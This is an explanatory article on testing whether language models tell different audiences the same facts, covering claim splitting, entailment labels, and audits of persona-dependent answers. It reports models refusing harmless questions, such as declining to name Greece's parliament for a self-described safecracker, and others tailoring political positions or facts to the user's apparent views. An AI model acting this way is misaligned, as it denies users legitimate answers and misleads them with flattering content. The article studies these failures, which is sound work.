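# Splitting explanations into claims and checking entailment to compare what different audiences are told

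## What is being tested when an explanation is compared across audiences?

When a prompt tells a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that the reader is a ten-year-old, the model usually uses shorter words and less detail than it would for an economist. Most readers want this adjustment, but few would want the facts to change too. An audience-invariance test checks whether the facts change. The tester asks the model the same question several times, each time with a different description of the reader, and compares the content of the explanations. The "audience" is only this description, so no actual child or economist has to read the explanations.

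For *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) collected 13,392 "why" questions and prompted GPT-4 and three smaller open models to answer them for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. They suggest that a high-school student who asks why the sky is blue might be content to learn that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, while a physics graduate might want the law that relates scattering to the inverse fourth power of wavelength. Joshi and colleagues wanted to know whether each text suited its reader. An audience-invariance test uses the same kind of texts to check whether they could all be true together and what each one leaves out.

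The check matters because some models answer factual questions less accurately when the prompt describes a reader with a basic reading level. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reported this of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models of that period. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) uses a similarity score for whole texts, which can show that two answers differ but not how, so the test described here compares individual statements.

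### One question, two explanations

Take the question of how higher interest rates affect prices. A model might write Text A for a pupil:

> "When the central bank raises interest rates, loans cost more, so people buy less, and prices stop rising almost at once."

And Text B for an economist:

> "A higher policy rate usually lowers inflation after one to two years, mainly by reducing demand and partly by strengthening the currency."

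The comparison starts by splitting each text into claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false on their own. Text A contains about four: higher rates make loans more expensive, more expensive loans make people buy less, buying less stops prices from rising, and all of this happens almost at once. Text B claims that a higher policy rate (the interest rate a central bank sets) usually lowers inflation, that the effect takes one to two years, that it comes mainly through demand, and that part of it comes through a stronger currency.

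The working rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) define a claim as a concrete assertion, true or false, that someone could check against reliable outside knowledge. They exclude pure conclusions and speculation unless the text attributes them to someone. This exclusion is sensible for fact-checking but suits explanations less well, because the conclusion may be what changes from one audience to the next.

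### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Each claim then goes to a checker, together with the other explanation, and the checker returns one of three labels. Entailment means a reader who accepts the first text would conclude that the second is true. Contradiction means the two cannot both be true of the same situation. Neutral means the first text doesn't settle whether the second is true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true of the photo.

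Definitions of entailment differ in how sure the reader must be, and the choice changes results. Bowman and colleagues asked for captions that were definitely true. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) points out that the field's standard definition is looser, requiring only that people reading the first text would typically infer that the second is most likely true. Text B never mentions the price of loans, but almost anyone who knows what a policy rate is would infer from it that borrowing gets more expensive. So Text B entails the pupil's claim about loans under the loose definition, but the label is neutral under the strict one.

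One statement can also entail another without being entailed by it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, explain this with sets of possible situations. If M(f) is the set of situations in which a statement f is true, then f entails g when M(f) lies inside M(g), meaning that g is true whenever f is. Given that prices have been climbing, "prices stop rising" entails "inflation falls". The reverse does not hold, because inflation can drop from 8% to 3% while prices keep rising. Text A is therefore stronger on this point, and a checker that tested entailment in only one direction could miss this.

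Two statements mean the same thing only if each entails the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this idea to group a model's answers, treating two answers as having the same meaning if and only if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "Paris." entails little on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

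Requiring entailment both ways is stricter than what people usually mean by "saying the same thing". In the hand-annotated corpus of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), only 64% of the pairs that annotators accepted as paraphrases had entailment both ways. Another 28% had it one way and 8% had none. Of the pairs with mutual entailment, 94% were also paraphrases. So the rule differs from people's judgment mostly by separating texts they would treat as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups as launch dates of a television service, although the exact day probably did not matter to the question.

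Explanations need to be split into claims because a passage with many statements may agree with another only in part. For this reason, in the same work, Farquhar and colleagues broke 21 model-written biographies into 150 factual claims before testing anything. If the mutual-entailment rule were applied to Texts A and B as wholes, it would correctly return "not the same", but that result would be nearly useless because it wouldn't show where the texts agree or differ.

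The checker can be an NLI model or an LLM judge. An NLI model is a classifier trained for natural-language inference, the task of labelling pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues used one called DeBERTa-large to judge whether two answers had the same meaning. They tested it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Those answers were short and much easier to judge than an explanation. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the definitions in a prompt and replies with a label.

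Human judgement is the standard for both, but people often disagree about which of the three labels applies. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people label each of 225 text pairs, and all five agreed on 105. Every pair came from those Bowman and colleagues had labelled neutral, which probably lowers the figure (in the original data, 58% of validated pairs got a unanimous label). But the annotators were not guessing, as their average confidence stayed above 4.6 on a six-point scale even on the pairs that split them. Bowman and colleagues found the weakest agreement on neutral and the strongest on contradiction. This is a problem for comparing audiences, because missing and extra content is labelled neutral.

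### Four kinds of difference

If we read entailment strictly and use Text B as the reference, the example contains all the differences the test has to tell apart.

| Point | Text A, for the pupil | Text B, for the economist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | "raises interest rates" | "a higher policy rate" | wording |
| Currency | nothing | "partly by strengthening the currency" | omission |
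| Loans | "loans cost more" | nothing | addition |
| Timing | "almost at once" | "after one to two years" | contradiction |

Differences in wording do not count against invariance. Register, the level and manner of the wording, should change between a pupil and an economist, and texts that share very few words can still entail each other. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) gives the example of "Yoga is used to calm down body and mind" and "Yoga helps you relax, physically and mentally".

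Contradiction does count. If prices respond only after one to two years, they do not respond almost at once, so at least one of the two readers has been told something false. But the texts contradict each other only if they describe the same situation. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other if there was one boat and are neutral if there were two. Annotators can't always assume that two sentences describe the same event, because then a report of a Supreme Court appointment would contradict a report of someone's lunch. The assumption is safer for two explanations that answer the same question. Texts A and B both describe what a rise in rates does in general, so they contradict each other. If Text A had described one particular rise in one country, the label would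 be neutral.

A claim that appears in only one of two texts can be called an omission from one or an addition to the other, so the choice of label is open to argument. If Text A is the reference, the currency is an addition in Text B. The terms have a fixed meaning only when there is a baseline, such as the default explanation that Joshi and colleagues also collected, which was written with no reader in mind.

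*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to rewrite fact-checking explanations for individual readers, is fairly permissive about omission. A rewrite may change the order, emphasis, amount of detail and wording, but it must keep the verdict, the factual claims, the attributions to sources and the necessary qualifications. Taken literally, keeping the factual claims leaves little room to shorten anything, yet one of the paper's four styles gives only the verdict and the shortest sufficient support for it. In practice, the paper's automatic auditor checks for a changed verdict, claims the evidence doesn't support, and overstatement, but doesn't require a rewrite to keep every piece of evidence. By that standard, the pupil's text can leave out the currency. Leaving out the single word "usually" is more serious, because without it Text A presents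 as certain an effect that Text B presents as only likely.

Partisan readers are the clearest example of why a test should count omissions. Two explanations of the same policy, one for each side, could contain only true claims and never contradict each other, yet give readers opposite pictures of the policy because each leaves out facts inconvenient to its readers' side. A test that ignored omissions would give the two explanations a perfect score.

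Additions range from harmless to serious. Joshi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 added details such as "playing in the park" for the youngest readers, and wrote their prompts to discourage this. An extra causal step, like the one about loans, may be helpful background, but it may also be wrong. Simplifications and analogies make it even harder to tell harmless additions from serious ones.

It makes sense to record omissions and additions separately from contradictions, and to decide afterwards how much weight to give each. Some checkers make that impossible. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that handle images and text, asks an LLM judge whether response A entails response B and whether B entails A. The prompt tells the judge to ignore differences in wording or level of detail and to look only at the core claim. That is reasonable for grouping short answers, but in an audience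 comparison it would hide most omissions before anyone had considered whether they mattered.

### Agreement between explanations is not accuracy

All of these labels compare explanations with each other, not with the facts. If the delay is really one to two years, a model that wrote "almost at once" for both the pupil and the economist would pass the test even though the claim is false. A contradiction proves that at least one text is wrong, but not which one.

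Researchers who compare a model's answers across languages have also had to distinguish accuracy from consistency. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes two ways the measures can differ. A model can score 60% in each of two languages but fail on entirely different questions, so its accuracy is equal in both but its consistency is low. It can also give the same wrong answer in both languages, which is perfectly consistent but inaccurate. Likewise, equal test scores for answers to pupils and to economists would not show that the two groups had received the same content.

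The two quantities are nonetheless entangled, because a model that always gives the right answer to a factual question automatically gives the same answer every time. A model may therefore look more consistent merely because it has become more accurate. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, separate the effects by sorting pairs of answers into three states: both correct, one correct, neither correct. They take the rate of agreement within each state under the old prompting method, apply it to the mix of states under the new one, and so obtain the consistency that better accuracy alone would produce:

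$$\text{expected consistency} = \sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree} \mid s)\, P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

Any agreement above what the formula predicts is a gain in consistency itself. When models worked through a question in several languages before answering, Diskind and colleagues measured 6 percentage points more agreement than the formula predicted.

The link between accuracy and consistency is looser for explanations than for one-line answers. Two fully accurate explanations cannot contradict each other, but they can omit quite different things and so may share little content.

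In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how often models are consistent but wrong. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in altered forms, for instance reworded, translated or with the answer options reordered, and sorted 23,170 results by consistency and correctness. Of the 2,014 wrong results, 1,213, or 60%, were highly consistent, and in 78% of those the model had given the identical wrong answer in every version. Consistency was still informative, since by their counts about 6% of the consistent results were wrong, against 34% of the inconsistent ones. But nearly all results were consistent, so most of the errors were too. Adding a second model would not have removed these consistent errors, because the two models shared 159 of them, while independent mistakes would have produced about 45 shared errors.

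Other work finds the same mixture, in proportions that depend on the model and the subject. Wu and colleagues placed irrelevant sentences in front of questions and measured how much the answers changed. Across 16 models, stability separated right answers from wrong ones very well in arithmetic word problems (0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but barely in high-school statistics (0.597). In statistics, they found a cluster of questions that models got wrong in the same way whatever the context, and they caution that "a model can be consistent and still wrong". *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that consistency under rewording increased with accuracy among larger models (a correlation of 0.79) but decreased with accuracy among smaller ones (−0.51), apparently because the weakest models repeat one answer however the question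 is worded.

That last pattern has a counterpart in audience tests, where a model that ignores the description of the reader and gives everyone the same text is perfectly invariant. Resck and colleagues treat adapting to the user as a separate requirement. In their example, a model that gives a user from Mexico the typical American answer in every language is consistent but has ignored the user. Adaptation to the audience therefore has to be measured separately. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, raters placed GPT-4's explanations at the intended level of education only about half the time, against 79% for explanations the researchers picked by hand from the web. A high invariance score for a model of that generation could therefore partly reflect a failure to adapt.

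## How have answers given to different people been compared so far?

Most studies of how models treat different audiences score how similar whole texts are, count correct answers to questions with known answers, or rate the political position an answer takes, rather than comparing individual claims. These methods are simpler than splitting texts into claims, but each would miss some of the differences between the pupil's and the economist's texts about interest rates.

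### Similarity of whole texts

In November 2025 *ConsistencyAI* tested 25 models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 15 topics, such as whether the US–Mexico border is secure. It drew 100 personas, which are short invented biographies, from a dataset that NVIDIA had built to resemble the US population. Each prompt gave a persona's age, sex, home town, job, education and personality and asked for five facts about one of the topics, for a total of 37,500 queries.

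The researchers turned each reply into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. They then compared the replies on each topic in pairs, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{cosine}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom cancels the size of the numbers, so only the direction of each list counts. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

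Average scores ran from 0.9137 for Grok-4 down to 0.6719 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outlier, since the next-lowest model scored 0.7878. The researchers use the mean, 0.8555, as a pass mark, but it only separates models that are more consistent than average from those that are less so. By topic, replies about the US trade deficit were the most alike (0.9245) and replies about housing costs the least (0.8208), perhaps because the government publishes standard monthly figures for trade, while housing data vary by region and type of sale.

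Some low scores probably have little to do with personas. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest score of any model on any topic, 0.4880 on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but 48 of its queries on that topic produced errors and several of its outputs were empty or invalid. Other missing answers did depend on the audience, as when Claude 3.5 declined to give facts 58 times, mostly to children.

The study's other measure ignores phrasing and looks only at names. A program picks out the named entities in each reply, such as organisations and agencies, and the researchers divide the number of names that both replies contain by the number that appear in either one:

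$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one reply about genetically modified food cites the FDA and the WHO, and another cites the WHO and the European Food Safety Authority, they share one name out of three and score 0.33. Comparing names is only a rough way to compare facts. Two replies that cite only the WHO, but for opposite conclusions, would score 1, and the two texts about interest rates name no organisations, so there would be nothing to compare.

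Models rarely give the same reply to the same prompt twice, so part of any difference between personas is due to chance. To measure this variation, the researchers sent each model the same prompt 100 times, using one persona and one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food. Measured by cosine similarity, 20 of the 25 models were less consistent across personas than with the single persona. Measured by named entities, 14 were less consistent, but if each model were equally likely to fall either way, at least 14 would do so about a third of the time. The researchers conclude that changing the persona mainly shifts emphasis and leaves the entities mostly unchanged.

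That may be right, but the control is limited. All 25 models got the same persona and topic, so if that one prompt happened to produce unusually predictable replies, it could have done so for many of them. The repeated replies were also all addressed to one reader, so they presumably shared a register. The control can therefore show how much a model's replies vary by chance, but not how much of the remaining difference is only wording.

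### Why the minors formed a separate cluster

When the researchers plotted embeddings of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies about border security, a small group stood apart from the rest, and all the replies in it had gone to readers under 21. These replies were simpler and used analogies, including one that compared border documents to a library card.

Suppose an adult reads that travellers must show documents at the border, and a child reads the same thing plus a comparison to showing a library card. Both are told the same thing about the border, but the mention of libraries moves the embedding of the child's text away from those of the replies to adults. So the separate cluster could come entirely from analogies and easier words. It could also mean that minors got fewer or different facts, and the score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

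Qwen3-Max's replies on the same topic also fell into two clusters. One began with border enforcement and went to readers aged 39 on average, while the other began with geography and went to readers aged 21 on average. This looks more like a difference in content, unless both kinds of reply went on to cover both subjects, in which case only the order differed.

A better embedding would not necessarily help. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, imagine an ideal one in which one part of the list, **c**, holds only what the researcher wants to measure and the rest, **z**, holds everything else, such as register, topic and length. The squared distance between two texts would then be

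$$\lVert \mathbf{e}_1-\mathbf{e}_2\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{c}_1-\mathbf{c}_2\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{z}_1-\mathbf{z}_2\rVert^2$$

and a large total could come from either term. In real embeddings the two parts are mixed together, so nobody can simply drop **z**. One remedy that Li and colleagues suggest is to rewrite all texts in a neutral style of similar length before embedding them. Splitting an explanation into plain claims does something similar.

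*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) measured how far wording can outweigh content when an embedding model compares texts. For each of 8,327 short texts, a language model wrote a wordier version that was meant to keep every fact and a near-copy that changed one fact, such as magnesium to beryllium. A small embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original 99.58% of the time. The test is harsh because the wordier versions were about five times as long as the originals, but the near-copies also came out clearly ahead in the quarter of cases with the least padding. Retraining the model on similar examples raised the share of correct rankings from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

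Adeola also ran the original, untrained model on sentence pairs from Bowman and colleagues' corpus, which have the three labels used in this kind of test.

| Pair of texts | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Original and near-copy with one fact changed | 0.99 |
| Original and wordier version with the same facts | 0.83 |
| Sentences labelled entailment | 0.52 |
| Sentences labelled neutral | 0.43 |
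| Sentences labelled contradiction | 0.30 |

Two texts with conflicting facts can thus score 0.99 or 0.30, depending largely on how many words they share. Contradictory sentences in the corpus often describe different scenes (dogs running in a field, pets sitting on a couch), so their embeddings are far apart, as they would be if the subject had changed. A low score between a pupil's text and an economist's could therefore mean that the texts disagree or only that they discuss different things, and texts with a high score may still contradict each other.

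Negation causes the same problem within a single sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence differ only in whether grants "may be available" or "may very well be available", and their similarity score is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the score to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some embeddings handle negation better, placing a negated sentence further from the original than a sentence with harmless noise added. But the separation weakened as sentences got longer, so these embeddings may also struggle with whole explanations.

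### Counting correct answers

Questions with known answers mostly avoid the problem of register, because an answer such as "the Danube" is correct in both a simple sentence and a technical one. *Who's Asking?* (October 2025) took questions from five existing test sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, biomedical research, graduate-level science and Wikipedia tables. It removed any that might be matters of opinion and put a one-sentence description of the person asking before each remaining question. It then compared the accuracy of six models with and without the description. All the models were also instructed to answer objectively.

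Some descriptions suited the question, and others came at random from a public collection. The random ones reduced accuracy most for the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 3, from 87.6% to 60.0% on trivia and from 40.2% to 18.1% on biomedical questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 hardly changed on trivia (92.8% to 92.3%) but dropped from 53.2% to 44.1% on biomedical questions. Descriptions that suited the question sometimes helped.

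The researchers also varied the reader's level and attitude for the three Claude models. Sonnet 3 got 40.8% of the biomedical questions right for advanced readers and 31.0% for basic ones. On obscure facts, Sonnet 3.5 scored 31.5% with no description of the reader, 14.5% when the reader seemed ready to believe anything, and 16.0% when the reader seemed to doubt everything. These models are old, but the risk may remain. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that models that adapt to a user's history sometimes give answers that fit the history instead of the facts.

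Many of the wrong answers in *Who's Asking?* were refusals or claims not to know, rather than false statements. The researchers sorted 2,000 cases in which a random description had changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them the model claimed not to know, and in 206 it declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the person asking. When a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to assist with illegal activities instead of answering "Greece".

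An accuracy score counts a refusal and a false answer the same, even though a reader who gets a refusal knows the question is still open, while a reader who gets a false answer believes something untrue. The bigger limitation is that the method works only for questions with one short answer, which rules out questions like "How do higher interest rates affect prices?"

### Rating political stance

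Many political questions have no agreed answer, so researchers rate the position the model takes on them. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026), Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. In most conversations the user revealed a randomly assigned view on the topic through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In the rest, the user revealed nothing beforehand.

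Two LLM judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if so, rated that position from 0 to 10. For abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases. The judges agreed in 93.9% of cases, and their ratings correlated at 0.74 with those of a human who coded 700 answers. Both judges were also among the systems being tested, so Timoneda repeated the analysis with each judge alone, and the main results held.

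The systems differed widely on abortion. GPT-5.5 refused to take a position in only 7% of its answers, and its average fell from 8.40 for strongly liberal users to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude took a position in 35% of answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of answers to everyone else. DeepSeek V4 Flash took a position in about a quarter of its answers, but these ranged from 8.21 for strongly liberal users to 0.09 for strongly conservative ones.

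If we scored every refusal as a 5, several of these systems would look centrist on average, even though one refused to answer anyone and another told liberals and conservatives opposite things. Timoneda therefore treats refusal as a separate result, and an audience-invariance test should do the same.

The effect depended heavily on the topic. All six systems moved towards the user's taste in pizza, so an inability to adapt does not explain why they moved so little on abortion. On climate change, four of the six systems' average scores for strongly sceptical and strongly convinced users differed by less than 0.2. Grok 4.3 averaged 6.78 for strongly sceptical users, 8.35 for strongly convinced users and 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing.

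The Grok result also shows that a stance score can miss differences in the claims answers make. The top of the climate scale combines two claims, that humans cause the warming and that it is serious. Most of Grok's answers to sceptics accepted the human cause but played down the seriousness, while about a quarter called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. The average score of 6.78 does not show this split. Two answers with the same score could also contain different evidence.

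Effect sizes are hard to compare across these studies, partly because the studies describe the user differently. *ConsistencyAI* used a full profile, *Who's Asking?* a single sentence, and Timoneda several turns of conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that names, and especially conversation histories written by a model, moved answers further from the baseline than explicit descriptions did.

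### What single claims would add, and what they would cost

An audit of advice on quitting smoking comes closer to comparing claims. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) searched 2,880 answers from six models for seven kinds of fact, such as prescription medicines and withdrawal symptoms. The questions came from 12 personas. By default, GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of those to 40-year-olds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included an average of 2.74 of the seven kinds of fact in its answers to self-described experts and 4.17 in its answers to novices.

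These counts show which fact was left out and for whom, which a similarity score can't show. We can then debate whether the omission was justified. Leaving the fact out for the teenagers is partly defensible, because US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents.

But Yousefi and colleagues looked for their seven facts by matching keywords, so a warning counted the same as a recommendation. When they instructed the models not to recommend the medicines to pregnant users, five of the six kept naming the drugs to advise against them, and the program still recorded a mention. A checker that judges entailment should distinguish "take varenicline" from "do not take varenicline". Claim-level comparison also takes its claims from the explanations themselves, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter.

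All this takes many more calls to a model. *ConsistencyAI* needed one embedding per reply, and $700 in credits helped to pay for the queries. Splitting texts into claims is more work. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a model split each sentence into claims, replaced pronouns and incomplete names, restored missing links of time, cause and comparison, added context, and finally checked that each claim was concrete enough to verify. After that, each claim still has to go to a checker along with the other explanation. With *n* audiences and *k* claims per explanation, comparing every explanation with every other takes

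$$n(n-1)k$$

checks. For 100 personas and five facts, counting each fact as one claim, that is 49,500 checks for a single topic and model, or about 18.6 million for the whole of *ConsistencyAI*. Comparing each reply only with one reference reply, in both directions, would cut the 49,500 to 990. A test with just two audiences and ten claims in each explanation needs only 20.

Comparing claims can also introduce errors. A model first decides where one claim ends and the next begins, then a checker assesses each claim, and either step can go wrong. Cosine similarity, by contrast, always gives the same score for the same two embeddings.

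## How is an explanation split into single claims, and how much does the method matter?

In a claim-by-claim comparison, every share is calculated by dividing by the number of claims. That number depends on the splitting method as well as the explanation. One method may produce four claims from a text and another twelve, and both lists can be correct.

### From text to list

Most methods work much like FActScore, a 2023 measure of the factual accuracy of model-written biographies. Software splits the text into sentences and puts each one into a prompt for a language model, after an instruction and several example sentences with their claims listed underneath. The model lists the new sentence's claims, and a program combines them with the claims from the other sentences.

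*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compares FActScore's prompt with several alternatives. FActScore's prompt consists of the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts" and eight worked examples. Seven of the examples are always the same, and a search program picks the eighth to resemble the new sentence.

The examples seem to matter more than the instruction. A second prompt with the same examples told the model to "split the sentence as much as possible" but produced almost the same number of claims per biography (32.9 against 32.6). When Wanner and colleagues kept the instruction nearly unchanged and wrote more fine-grained examples, the number rose to 43.5.

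Splitting an explanation one sentence at a time also seems to help. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested prompts on 635 sentences for which people had written out the facts. Lists made one sentence at a time were consistently closer to the human lists than those made from a whole response at once. The best combination, in which Gemini 3 Pro rewrote each sentence to make sense alone and then split it, scored 81.8 out of 100. However, the score is based on shared words, so correct claims in different words lower it.

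However, a model that sees one sentence at a time can miss reasoning that runs across sentences. Text A puts its whole chain of causes into one sentence, but a text for a younger child might say "Loans cost more. So people buy less." A model that splits these sentences separately may return two claims and no causal link. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reduces this risk in longer texts by also showing the model the preceding passage.

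The program that extracts claims from a model's output can also fail to read the model's list. When this happens in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of fact-checking, the program counts the whole input as one claim. In an audience comparison, a formatting error like this would change the number of claims even if the text stayed the same.

### Rules, prompts and the smallest possible claims

PredPatt, another method in the comparison, uses rules instead of a prompt. A parser works out the sentence's grammar, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, and the rules pull out each verb or description with the words that belong to it. The pieces are often ungrammatical, so Wanner and colleagues had a language model turn them into proper sentences. Some of the results were still odd, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's two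 degrees, and "Rights are civil", from a mention of civil rights.

Wanner and colleagues based their own method on ideas from philosophy. Bertrand Russell argued in 1918 that the simplest facts are that a thing has a property or that things are related. A later approach in linguistics, which builds on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, breaks a sentence into statements about one or two things, treating events as things too. Wanner and colleagues split FActScore's 21 example sentences by hand in this way and put the resulting claims into the prompt. For example, "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" becomes four claims, one for the nationality and one for each job.

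None of these methods splits as finely as a person can. From one sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and films, the researchers extracted 15 claims by hand, including that he died in April and that he died in 1980. Their prompt and PredPatt each produced eight claims, though one of PredPatt's was the fragment "That continue to inspire", and FActScore's prompt produced six. All three methods kept the date in a single claim.

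This approach probably suits biographies better than explanations, because biographies consist largely of plain facts about one person. Text A, for example, begins with "when", and a careless split would turn that condition into a claim that the central bank is raising rates now.

### Text A, split coarsely and finely

A coarse split of Text A gives two claims:

1. When the central bank raises interest rates, loans cost more, so people buy less.
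2. When the central bank raises interest rates, prices stop rising almost at once.

A fine split gives seven:

1. The central bank can raise interest rates.
2. When it does, loans cost more.
3. When it does, people buy less.
4. People buy less because loans cost more.
5. When it does, prices stop rising.
6. Prices stop rising because people buy less.
7. Prices stop rising almost at once.

Suppose we compare each list with Text B, using a checker that reads entailment strictly but overlooks the missing "usually". It finds one contradiction in each list, because the texts disagree about the timing however we split them, but the shares differ quite a lot between lists.

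| Split of Text A | Claims | Text B entails | Text B contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 | 0 (0%) | 1 (50%) |
| Medium (the four claims given earlier) | 4 | 0 (0%) | 1 (25%) |
| Fine | 7 | 2 (29%) | 1 (14%) |

The fine split also shows agreement that is lost in the others. Text B mentions lower demand, so it entails that people buy less. The coarse split combines that claim with one about the price of loans, which Text B leaves out, so Text B does not entail the combined claim.

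### What makes a good list of claims

A good list is complete, meaning that the claims together contain everything in the source text. Wanner and colleagues call this "coverage", but in an audience comparison coverage is the share of one explanation's claims that the other entails. The two are independent. For example, the coarse list above contains everything in Text A, but Text B entails none of its claims.

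*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) measures completeness by joining the claims back together and using an NLI model to estimate the probability that they entail the source text. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a check that takes less compute, counting how many of the names, dates and figures remain after the split. That may work for news, but Text A contains none of these, so a split that lost half of it would still get a perfect score.

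The claims should also be faithful, which means that the source text supports each of them. For a source text *s* and a list of *n* claims, Huang computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,s \text{ entails } c_i\,]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the source entails the claim and 0 otherwise.

Prompted language models do well at producing claims that the source sentence supports. Wanner and colleagues had a second model check the claims, and it classified between 93.9% and 98.1% of them as supported, depending on the prompt, compared with 86.0% of PredPatt's claims.

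High faithfulness means few invented claims, but it doesn't determine how many claims there should be. All three lists for Text A are faithful and complete, yet one is more than three times as long as another. A splitter could even return the whole explanation as a single claim and score 100% on both faithfulness and completeness.

Atomicity is the quality that concerns size, and it means that each claim holds only one piece of information. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim as

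$$\log_2(\text{number of pieces of information})$$

so a claim with one piece scores 0, two pieces score 1 and four pieces score 2. (They call this number atomicity, although a higher value means a less atomic claim.) Someone still has to decide what one piece is. Tran and colleagues look for grammatical signs of a second statement, such as an "and" between two clauses that each have their own subject. By that rule, "He was a composer and conductor" is a single claim, but the method based on Russell would split it in two.

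Finally, the claims should not repeat each other. FActScore's prompt split the sentence about Nash's aptitude for mathematics and his two degrees into nine claims, six of which repeat that he earned a degree in mathematics, with varying details. If another text said that he had studied physics, that one disagreement would count as six contradictions out of nine claims, compared with two out of 12 for the list the researchers wrote by hand.

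Liu and colleagues found the same problem in their own method. From a sentence about a footballer who won two trophies with one club, it extracted two copies of the fact that he played for the club, giving four units instead of three. They now count repeated units once, which brought their accuracy scores closer to those from human annotators.

Tran and colleagues remove repeated claims automatically, treating two claims as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.92. But in Adeola's test, near-copies with one changed fact scored 0.99 on average, so with a similar embedding model this rule might delete a claim that differs from another only in a number.

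### DecompScore

Wanner and colleagues wanted a single figure for comparing splitting methods, and their DecompScore is the average number of faithful claims per text. For a method *D* and a set of texts *P*,

$$\text{DecompScore}(D) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \left|\{\,c \in D(p) : \text{the source sentence supports } c\,\}\right|$$

The paper's own prompt scored highest, at 42.3, against 31.7 for FActScore's prompt, 29.2 for PredPatt and 20.0 for the prompt from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia.

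Splitting an explanation more finely raises the score, provided that the claims are faithful. Huang objects that a model could also raise it by paraphrasing the same claim, and that the score doesn't measure whether the list is complete. The nine claims about Nash show that repetition is a realistic worry. Wanner and colleagues partly guard against it by also reading some of the lists, but the score alone isn't enough to tell fine splitting from repetition.

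Huang's alternative is to put claims into the same group if one entails the other and then compute the entropy of the groups:

$$-\sum_{C} P(C)\log P(C)$$

Here *P(C)* is the share of claims in group *C*. Four distinct claims score log 4, or about 1.39. If two of the four mean the same thing, the score drops to 1.04. If the splitter returns the whole text as one claim, the score is 0. The score also rises with the amount of content, so eight distinct claims score 2.08. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing two splits of the same explanation, but not for comparing a short text for a pupil with a long one for an economist.

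### The same biographies with different scores

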